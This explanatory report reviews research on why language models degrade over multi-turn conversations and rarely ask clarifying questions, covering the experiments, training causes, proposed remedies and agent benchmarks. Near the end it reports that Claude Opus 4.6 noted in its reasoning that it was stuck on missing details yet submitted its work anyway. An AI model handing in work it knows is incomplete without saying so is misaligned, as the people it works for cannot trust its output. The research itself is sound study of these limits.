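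Scores fell about as much for stronger models as for weaker ones. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 38%, almost the same drop as for Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they reply, did no better than the others.

Few people would spread a request over as many messages as the simulated user did, so the researchers also tried larger pieces. They took 31 instructions that split into eight pieces and regrouped each into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The researchers conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there are two. That seems roughly true of GPT-4o-mini, the other model they tested, but GPT-4o became less reliable as the number of pieces grew.

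### Early answers and what follows from them

By the last message, the user has supplied all the details, but the model still uses them badly because it went wrong earlier, when some were missing.

The researchers blame much of the problem on models answering too soon. In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first tried to answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, while those in which it waited until the final fifth scored 64.4. An early answer has to include guesses, which may conflict with what the user says next. The comparison doesn't prove that answering early lowers scores, since harder instructions might also be more likely to draw early answers.

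Models also seemed to build on their old answers when they should have started again. Their answers usually grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to instructions given all at once. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, perhaps because they still contained code written for an earlier guess.

Runs with longer replies also tended to score lower. The researchers compared runs of the same instruction by the same model, so harder instructions can't explain this. In five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more guesses, which the model then confuses with the user's requirements. This could be why reasoning didn't help, since reasoning models' replies were about a third longer.

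In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to the newest documents, compared with 8% each to those from the second and third turns. A chatbot might overlook a requirement mentioned in the middle of a long chat in the same way, though the researchers measured this only for documents.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user wants. In its experiments, a second model used past conversations to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the fall in performance. This explanation fits the finding that aptitude fell much less than reliability. It doesn't rule out harm from early answers, because a model that has misread a request may well answer it too soon.

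### Recaps, lower temperature and starting again

Laban and colleagues tried several remedies. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 with split ones. Having the simulated user repeat all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the split-instruction average to 65.3. Having the user tell the model at the end that its answers had been wrong, then restate everything in one list, raised it from 59.1 to 76.6.

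The same kind of list scored 90.9 at the start of a new conversation. The model had the same information in both cases, so the 14-point difference suggests that the old conversation lowered the score.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, made replies much more reliable only when the instructions were complete. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with complete instructions. With split instructions it was still 29.7, even when the simulated user was also at the lowest setting. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change everything that follows.

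The researchers therefore recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. A user who doesn't want to write that message can ask the chatbot to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into a new chat. Even repeating the same information in a new chat may help, because results vary so much from run to run.

This is sensible advice, but the researchers tested it only indirectly. Their one-message lists contained exactly what the user wanted, whereas a chatbot's summary may include its own guesses, so the user should read it before pasting it into a new chat. The old conversation may still influence the new one if the chatbot can draw on past chats, as ChatGPT can.

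### Simulated users and models that expected nothing more

The researchers believe that real conversations go worse than their simulated ones. Their simulated users eventually supplied every necessary fact and never gave up in frustration. Simulated patients also did better than real people in the Oxford trial. But the simulated users seldom objected to a wrong answer, and a real user who objected might get the chatbot to correct it.

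*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on threads of questions from real patients instead of simulated conversations, and also found lower scores after the opening question. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the next ones, while Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 51.9. But these patients were asking follow-up questions, which may have been harder, so the fall isn't directly comparable with Laban's.

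All six of Laban's tasks also start from a complete, already written instruction. A person writing a retirement toast may find out what they want only by reading a draft, so they can't put it all in the first message. The researchers didn't test creative writing, so they can't say how much the early drafts would hurt the final one.

Another objection is that nobody told the models to expect more details. The researchers reply that a developer wouldn't know this in advance. When they told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. It gained about seven points on code but lost six on commands for other software.

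That instruction allowed the model to ask questions but didn't tell it to wait. A user who knows that more is coming can say, "I'll send the details in several messages. Don't answer until I say that's everything." The researchers didn't test this, but it is meant to prevent the early answers that they think cause much of the problem.

### Reruns on newer models

All 15 models are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the tests on newer models. The average fall had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement was largest in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

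*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reused 414 of the original instructions. The eight models it tested, some of them small or old, averaged 91.7% with complete instructions and 55.4% with split ones. With split instructions, the newer models did much better on code than on anything else. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 99% of the Python tasks right either way, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%. In maths, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% to 77% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 95% to 65%.

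On database queries, all three of these models fell from at least 94% to 42% or 43%. Two other models in the experiment, including one that anyone can download and run, also ended up at 42% or 43%. It would be strange for five such different models to be equally bad at following a conversation. Something in the test may have lowered all their scores, such as a detail that the split instructions didn't make clear enough.

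Other tests find a gap in newer models, though it varies. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in a single one. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that look up information before answering. Most lost accuracy over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. For some search methods, combining the conversation into one message closed the gap completely. Training can also help, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss in the models it trained.

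### When the user changes their mind

In the original experiments, later messages only added details to the request. Real users also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested these changes with newer models in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, then mention that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn and finally ask to book a table.

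The researchers built each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer. They invented an earlier task for the user to switch from, or a wrong detail for the user to correct, but the conversation always ended with the original problem. They could therefore score the last answer in the usual way. GPT-5.5 got these percentages right:

| What the simulated user did | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
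|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole problem at once | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Added details later, twice | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrected a detail, twice | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switched task, twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Did all three, twice each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 lost only three or four points in maths and database queries when details came late. This is much better than the results in the rerun by Chen and colleagues, perhaps because the user added details only twice and the models and database problems were different. A current user who adds one or two details to a simple request probably loses little, but this isn't true of every task, since scores in web research fell by 19 points.

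The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the experiments used only 50 software problems and 100 each for databases and research. GPT-5.5 even did better at software repair when the user corrected details than when it was given the whole problem at once.

Switching tasks hurt performance most in maths and database queries, probably because the model had to keep some of the earlier details and drop others. The length of the conversation wasn't the cause. When Tack and colleagues stretched a maths conversation from four turns to seven by repeating messages, GPT-5.1 scored 87.5%, compared with 87.0% before. When they filled the extra turns with more changes, it scored 82.0%.

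When asked to state what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time after two added details but only 82% after two switches. Telling GPT-5.5 to begin by listing all the conditions that still applied improved its database scores, and a user could easily add that instruction to a prompt. An accurate recap from the simulated user helped more, raising the score after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% for a complete request.

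Even a change the user rejects can cause errors. In one of Chen's examples, a shopper buying four bags considers two, then sticks with four. The correct answer is the same as if the shopper had never mentioned two. But rejected suggestions like this lowered the eight models' average score from 55.4% to 47.4%, and accepted ones lowered it to 49.9%.

Extra discussion caused some of this, since two harmless clarifying questions from the user also lowered the average, to 51.0%. But in 59.6% of the new errors after a rejected suggestion, the final answer contained the rejected detail, apparently because the models treated it as something the user still wanted.

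Putting everything in one message reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The average was 84.2% when a single message included both the suggestion and its rejection, and 91.7% when it didn't mention the suggestion. Someone who starts again with a full prompt should therefore write only "four bags" and leave out the two they decided against.

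## Why chatbots answer ambiguous questions instead of asking

A model that answers before it has all the details has to guess some of them, and a wrong guess can spoil the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question would often prevent this. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often models ask for clarification when a question has more than one reading. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real Google searches. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and the other 425 as having one clear reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses took the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

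Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Eight of the ten recognised at least 60% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them. But when they were answering, none asked a clarifying question in more than 5.4% of its replies. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
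|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models can often tell when a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The figures for clear questions make it doubtful that models can often tell. GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions, but it also called half of the clear ones ambiguous. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the ten models were right 51% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification every time it judged a question ambiguous, about a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary.

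Annotators can miss real ambiguities, so some of the "clear" questions may not have been clear. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also flagged 52% of the questions that people had deliberately rewritten to be specific. So these models rarely asked for clarification and were also poor at telling when they should.

Compared with people, the chatbots also attributed too much ambiguity to shared names and too little to scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent or a single battlefield. Many everyday requests probably leave their scope unstated too.

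Giving the models Wikipedia passages along with each question made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often. Claude Haiku asked about 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them, while Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages can supply facts about every Annie without showing which one the user meant.

The test was like a quiz, and its instructions told the models to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking. Most of the models are also old, and the paper calls the two Claude models version 3.5 in most places but version 4.5 in one table. The labels are rough too. GPT-5 nano, which sorted the replies, labeled 91.7% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as plain answers, 0.3% as requests for clarification and none as refusals. That leaves 8% unaccounted for, so the true rate of asking could be several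 points higher.

Other evidence suggests that models vary in how often they ask clarifying questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked somewhat more often in the health study by Sayres and colleagues, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks more readily than its earlier models.

### What people do in the same position

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people across 300 written conversations. In each conversation, one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or trying to persuade a stranger to donate to charity. For each message that person had sent, GPT-3.5 received the preceding conversation and wrote its own version of the message.

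In one lesson, a student mentions being the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher checks what the student means by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead says that's great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility.

The researchers counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these. Even people rarely asked clarifying questions, which made up 3.8% of the teachers' messages and 3.1% of the supporters'. GPT-3.5 asked them in 0.6% of its messages as a teacher and never as a supporter.

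*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared real chat logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat with a set of conversations in which people played the assistant.

| Share of messages | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding or rewords a request | about 23% | about 7% |
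| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The humans in that comparison were the chatbots' own users. People playing the assistant asked for clarification as rarely as the chatbots did, so the figure doesn't show that a human assistant would have asked more often.

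The third row is better evidence of a problem. Users had to correct or reword their requests far more often with a chatbot, and one correction often led to another. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of conversations opened with a correction or rewording, and each such message had a 30% chance of being followed by another. However, Shaikh and colleagues warn that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks differed between the sets of conversations.

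The researchers also built a test from 1,740 real opening messages, only some of which needed a question in reply. "I need to remove a heart" needs one, and so does "What causes tailbone pain?", though less urgently. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly handled 96% of the messages that needed no question, but only about 2% of those that did. The researchers had sorted the messages by predicting what the user would do next, so some labels may be wrong, but a few wrong labels are unlikely to explain a score of 2%.

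### How training can reward a guess

OpenAI admitted when it launched ChatGPT that its models usually guessed what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that the habit comes from the way companies collect ratings for post-training. They use a question about football, which GPT-4 and Gemini both answered as if the word could mean only one sport. The process works roughly like this:

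1. A model writes two replies to the football question. One reply assumes American football and gives an answer, while the other asks which sport the user means.
2. A rater reads the conversation so far and picks the better reply. The answer looks finished. The clarifying question hasn't helped anyone yet, and the rater never sees the answer it would have led to.
3. Many choices like this train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply a rater would prefer. Some methods skip this step and use the choices directly.
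4. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that score well, so it learns to guess.

Combining the ratings can further favor guessing over asking. Suppose a question mentions football, and three of five raters take it to mean American football while the other two take it to mean soccer. An answer about American football can win a majority vote even though it fails the other two raters. A clarifying question could have served all five, but only after another turn.

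Zhang and colleagues call their explanation speculation, but Shaikh and colleagues had already found some support for it in 2023 in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of paired replies in which a model had chosen the better of each pair. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs nudges a model away from asking questions.

They then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. In the first, it learned to copy good replies, which made no clear difference to how well its questions and acknowledgements matched the places where people had used them. In the second, it learned from the UltraFeedback preferences, and the match got steadily worse. The number of clarifying questions didn't fall, though. The final model asked them at a rate of 0.9%, compared with 0.5% before, a difference that could be chance. In a second group of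 models, trained on ratings from real people, the number fell as well, by 7% to 12% on average.

Ratings probably aren't the only cause. The 2025 paper by Shaikh and colleagues cites research showing that models tend to follow instructions even before anyone trains them to, perhaps because the text they learn from contains many instructions followed by their results. Even if raters preferred clarifying questions, a model that can't tell an ambiguous question from a clear one wouldn't ask at the right moment.

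### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

Raters may undervalue clarifying questions because they can't see what comes next, so Zhang and colleagues let the conversation run for another turn before scoring it. They used questions that several annotators had answered differently, and treated each answer as belonging to a different user.

A direct answer earns the share of users it satisfies. A clarifying question goes to every simulated user, each one replies, and the model then answers each of them separately. The question earns the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted:

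score = number of users who get their answer ÷ number of users

If four users ask the same question but each wants a different answer, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 0.25. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them scores 0.75 and is preferred. When the original question is clear, both approaches may score 1, and the researchers prefer the direct answer in a tie so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

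They trained three small models this way. The results for Llama 3 are below. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the model's answers match what users expected.

| Llama 3, trained to | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, by copying examples | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always ask, with an ordinary reward model | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
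| Always ask, scored by the final answer | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Choose whether to ask, scored by the final answer | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Scoring with the ordinary reward model, which was trained on ratings of single replies, added nothing for Llama 3, while scoring by the final answer added five points. This is good evidence for the explanation because both versions used the same candidate questions and differed only in scoring.

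It's odd that asking helped so much with clear questions, which should have needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues think that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. GPT-4, which played the user, may also have helped too much because it knew the intended answer. The researchers threw out any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still be strong hints.

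The last row of the table matters most for a product, because users don't want a chatbot that questions everything. When the models could choose whether to ask, they asked for clarification on about 56% to 61% of the questions and lost a good part of the gain. Their choices weren't much better than chance either, which suggests that learning when to ask was harder than learning to ask a useful question. The Llama 2 version agreed with the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when a question was clear and it already had the right answer, with 61.9% against 55.4%.

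### Rewarding the whole conversation

A quiz question needs one more turn at most, but someone writing an article may need ten. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user carries on the conversation for a turn or two. The reply's reward is the average, over several of these imagined continuations, of

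goal score + engagement score − length penalty

The goal score measures how close the conversation came to what the user wanted, for example by checking whether the code passed its tests. Another model assigns the engagement score. The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a limit, so a pointless question loses points for the extra text the user has to read and write.

In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes code that also lowercases the text and removes common words, which the user didn't request. CollabLLM first asks about these choices. A judge that scored the helpfulness of each reply in isolation rated the ordinary model's reply higher because it looked more complete, although the code was wrong. The CollabLLM reward was higher for the question, and by a wide margin once it included the next two turns.

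Training raised the success rate of the underlying model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, from 9.3% to 13.0% on code and from 11.0% to 16.5% on hard maths problems. Instructing the model to ask questions, without any training, raised the rates to 11.0% and 12.5%. All of these scores are modest. Training also doubled the model's interactivity rating on documents, from 46 to 92, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewarded something very similar.

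On a separate set of questions about short passages, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Someone with mostly clear questions might well prefer GPT-4o.

### Whether people like being asked

Wu and colleagues then tested their model, CollabLLM, with 201 paid participants, who wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant used CollabLLM, the ordinary Llama model, or the same Llama model with an instruction to ask questions, without knowing which.

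Participants who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the ordinary model and finished 10.4% sooner. Ratings fell after the sixth turn in conversations with the ordinary model but rose with the other two. One participant liked CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". This helps with the gulf of envisioning, where a user hasn't yet decided what a good result would be.

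The assistant that was simply told to ask questions was the slowest of the three. Its users took about 6% longer than those with the ordinary model, by the paper's figures. One complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user also had to repeat information they had already given. People seem to welcome questions that move the work along but dislike ones they have already answered.

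The study's design favored chatbots that ask questions in some ways. Every participant had to stay for at least eight turns, so nobody could take a quick draft and leave, which is what many people want from a chatbot. Participants were also writing for a study, with only a rough idea of what they wanted to say, and someone who has the facts ready may have less patience for questions. The people in the health study, who came with real questions of their own, did not clearly prefer the chatbot that asked more.

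Adding "ask me questions first" to a prompt may make a chatbot ask too many questions. In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up when necessary. Follow-up questions then appeared in 42% of its emotional support messages, compared with 28% of people's, and it was no better at choosing when to ask a clarifying question. Instructions that specify what to ask about, like those in Google's symptom checker, are probably safer.

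### When a question is worth its cost

Guessing has advantages. Most requests have one likely meaning, and a user who gets a decent draft at once can correct it. A question makes the user read and type before getting anything. Shaikh and colleagues point out that questions may also lead people to reveal private details they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. They suggest using decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, to decide when a model should ask.

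A simple version of that idea compares the time a question is likely to save with the time it takes. Ask when

p × q × C > A

where *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *q* is the chance that the question would fix it, *C* is the cost of a wrong result and *A* is the cost of asking.

Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, a clarifying question would prevent the mistake 80% of the time, and a wrong result would waste ten minutes. Asking saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 minutes, so the chatbot should ask if the user needs only half a minute to read and answer the question. If a wrong result would waste only one minute, asking saves an average of 0.24 minutes, which is less than the half minute it takes, so the chatbot should guess. With these chances, asking saves time overall if a mistake would waste more than about 2.1 minutes.

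The rule fits the cases in this report fairly well. If the landlord letter has a wrong date that the tenant can fix in ten seconds, a question isn't worth the interruption. If the letter threatens to withhold rent and the tenant sends it without noticing, the mistake is far more serious. When someone asks about a sudden headache, a wrong guess may be fatal, so even a small chance of one justifies a question.

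A question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer or ignores the question, as most people did in one round of the health study. If *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in the ten-minute example, the saving drops to 0.3 minutes and asking is no longer worthwhile. Users are more likely to answer a short question at the end of a short reply than one in the middle of a page of advice.

Stating an assumption can be worthwhile even when asking a question isn't. Suppose a chatbot guesses wrong 30% of the time, and each wrong guess wastes a minute of the user's time. Suppose also that a line such as "I've assumed this is for adults" takes five seconds to read and lets the user catch half of the wrong guesses early enough to avoid wasting that minute. The line saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 minutes, or nine seconds, which is more than the five seconds spent reading it. This works only if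 the user can recognise the mistake and reads the line before acting on the reply.

The chatbot usually has no information about how serious a mistake would be, but the user often knows. The user can write "I'm printing 500 copies, so ask me before you guess" when a mistake would be serious, or "Just give me a rough version" when it would matter little.

### Estimating the chance of a wrong guess

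Su and Cardie's results suggest that *p* is the hardest quantity for a model to supply. Two methods from 2026 try to estimate it from answers instead of asking a model whether the question looks ambiguous.

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, give the same request to several different models and group the replies by meaning. If the request is clear, the replies should mostly agree. If it isn't, each model is likely to fill the gap in its own way. They measure the disagreement with entropy, a number that is zero when every reply falls into one group and rises as the replies spread out:

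entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...)

Here p₁ is the share of replies in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. A request counts as needing clarification if the result is above 0.45. This threshold is low enough to be crossed when just one of five models gives a different reply from the other four, which produces about 0.50 with natural logarithms.

The system then drafts several clarifying questions about different missing details, has a simulated user answer each one, and runs the models again. It keeps the question whose answer reduces their disagreement most. If someone asks for a coffee shop recommendation, that question might be which city they're in. The system does this only to prepare training examples, so the finished chatbot is a single model that runs without the others.

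Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign that a question lacks information. Models may disagree about a complete question because it is hard, or agree about an incomplete one because they all make the same guess. Five models asked for the landlord letter would probably all treat the broken boiler as news to the landlord, even though the tenant might already have phoned. To catch requests that lack essential information even when the answers agree, Yang and colleagues have another model check the request itself for gaps. A further model decides when the two signals conflict.

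Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that the right response also depends on what information each model has learned. For example, a user might ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model with information about both films has a reason to ask which one the user means, or to give both names. A model with information about only one can't offer a second name and may have no reason to ask.

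Their method has a model list the answers it considers possible, write a more specific version of the question for each one, and then answer those new questions. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If several answers remain, the chatbot can ask the user which one they meant. If none remain, it may be better for the chatbot to say it doesn't know. Larger models found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of finding them all.

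This is a reason to expect better models to ask better questions, at least about public facts. It applies less to private facts, such as the tenant's two phone calls.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's written rules have moved towards a mixture of guessing and asking. The first version of its Model Spec listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its defaults, as reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The 2025 version changed this to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The later wording is better because it lets the model state its assumptions when a question would be too much trouble. But "appropriate" still leaves the model to judge when a question is worth asking.

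OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what someone wants. Under the rule above, this is an attempt to lower the chance of a wrong guess before any question comes up. It should help unless the memory is out of date, in which case it should do harm.

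Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so the balance between guessing and asking has probably not changed much.

Under a similar rule in Anthropic's constitution, Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Neither company wants its chatbot to ask about every gap, which is sensible because ordinary requests contain so many. The difficulty is judging which requests are genuinely ambiguous, since the models in Su and Cardie's test called many clear questions ambiguous.

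These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes this line as a warning to teams that rely on ChatGPT's memory. Users can test whether a chatbot will ask a clarifying question by deliberately leaving something important out of a request.

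## Agents that search and act: when they ask and whether asking helps

An agent can do a lot of work on a wrong guess before the user sees any of it, whereas a wrong guess in a chat usually leads to just one bad reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 actions to build a table for a quarterly report and only then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. An email sent to the wrong person is harder to correct. Agents therefore have more reason than ordinary chatbots to ask before acting. Experiments in 2026 found that they often didn't, and that simply making them ask may not help.

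### Well-cited answers to a different question

A deep research agent searches the web many times, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out when they ask for such a report. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu. When a report fell short, they rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first.

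In 45% of these cases, the first question lacked a limit on its scope, such as a time period or a place. It lacked a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as what to compare, in 33%. Studies in this area rarely observe real people with real questions. This one did, but it had only three people, and the percentages exclude questions that worked the first time.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. They gave the complete and incomplete versions to three agents and had another model score every report against the complete question. These are the average scores, out of 1, on the test called ResearchQA:

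| Version of the question | DR Tulu | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5.4 with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Without preferences | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Without limits on scope | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| With vague words for technical terms | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Without any of these | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because only 27 of the 500 questions stated a preference that could be removed. Losses were smaller on the other two tests, and removing one kind of detail sometimes made no clear difference. Removing everything lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test.

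One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Sometimes the agent guessed the missing details correctly. When "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed the right chemicals and scored higher than it had with the original wording.

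The citations were about as reliable when questions lacked details as when they were complete, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. For GPT-5.4, 71% of the cited sources supported the claim with complete questions and 69% with the least complete ones. DR Tulu's rate was poor in both cases, at about 50%.

The searches help explain how an agent can support its claims and still miss what the user wanted. When the user's question lacked details, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agents had read. The agents also switched between aspects of the topic more often and found more new documents, but they didn't use those documents more in later searches.

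The agents seldom asked for clarification. Even when all three kinds of detail were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in only 13% to 18% of its runs, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%. The agents stated an assumption more often than they asked, but they usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. The assumptions may not have caused the loss, because agents may state them mainly when the gap is large, as Wen and colleagues suggest. Reports also got no credit for stating an assumption that would let the user spot a wrong guess. But a user who spots one in a finished report has to wait for a new report, so it makes sense to ask the agent for its assumptions before it starts searching, much as some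 products show a plan first.

Wen and colleagues advise users to put scope and exact terms ahead of preferences. That is good advice for people who know the terms, but a beginner may be using a research agent to learn them. Beginners could start with a short search that asks for the relevant terms.

### Gaps that appear once the work has started

Some missing details are hard to notice from the request alone. An agent asked to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database may have to look through the data before it finds that nothing there defines "quick". In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks around gaps like this, half database queries and half software jobs.

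Leading models could already do the original tasks. Trained annotators then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five details in each, choosing details that an agent couldn't work out or guess. The agent could question a stand-in for a human colleague, who supplied the correct detail if the question was about one of those details and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

In April 2026, the four models tested completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the software tasks when given every detail, counting a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. When the models had to decide whether to ask, the best result was 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. (The paper's table lists 39.3% and 9.4%, but the drop is very large either way.) The models had the skill to do the tasks and a colleague with the answers, so the difficulty was noticing which details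 were missing and asking for them.

The test is also strict. An agent has to fill every gap to pass, so it can ask about most of them and still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on database tasks, asked questions about 61% of the gaps. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual result.

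An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score depends on both the share of gaps an agent finds and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on database tasks but 29.9% on software tasks, where every model asked about fewer than half of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues think models have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual choice instead of asking.

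The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, and wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. An agent told to "ask me any questions before you begin" will therefore leave out many useful questions. "Stop and ask if you find something you can't settle from the files" is a better instruction, although the agents in this test had a similar one and still did badly.

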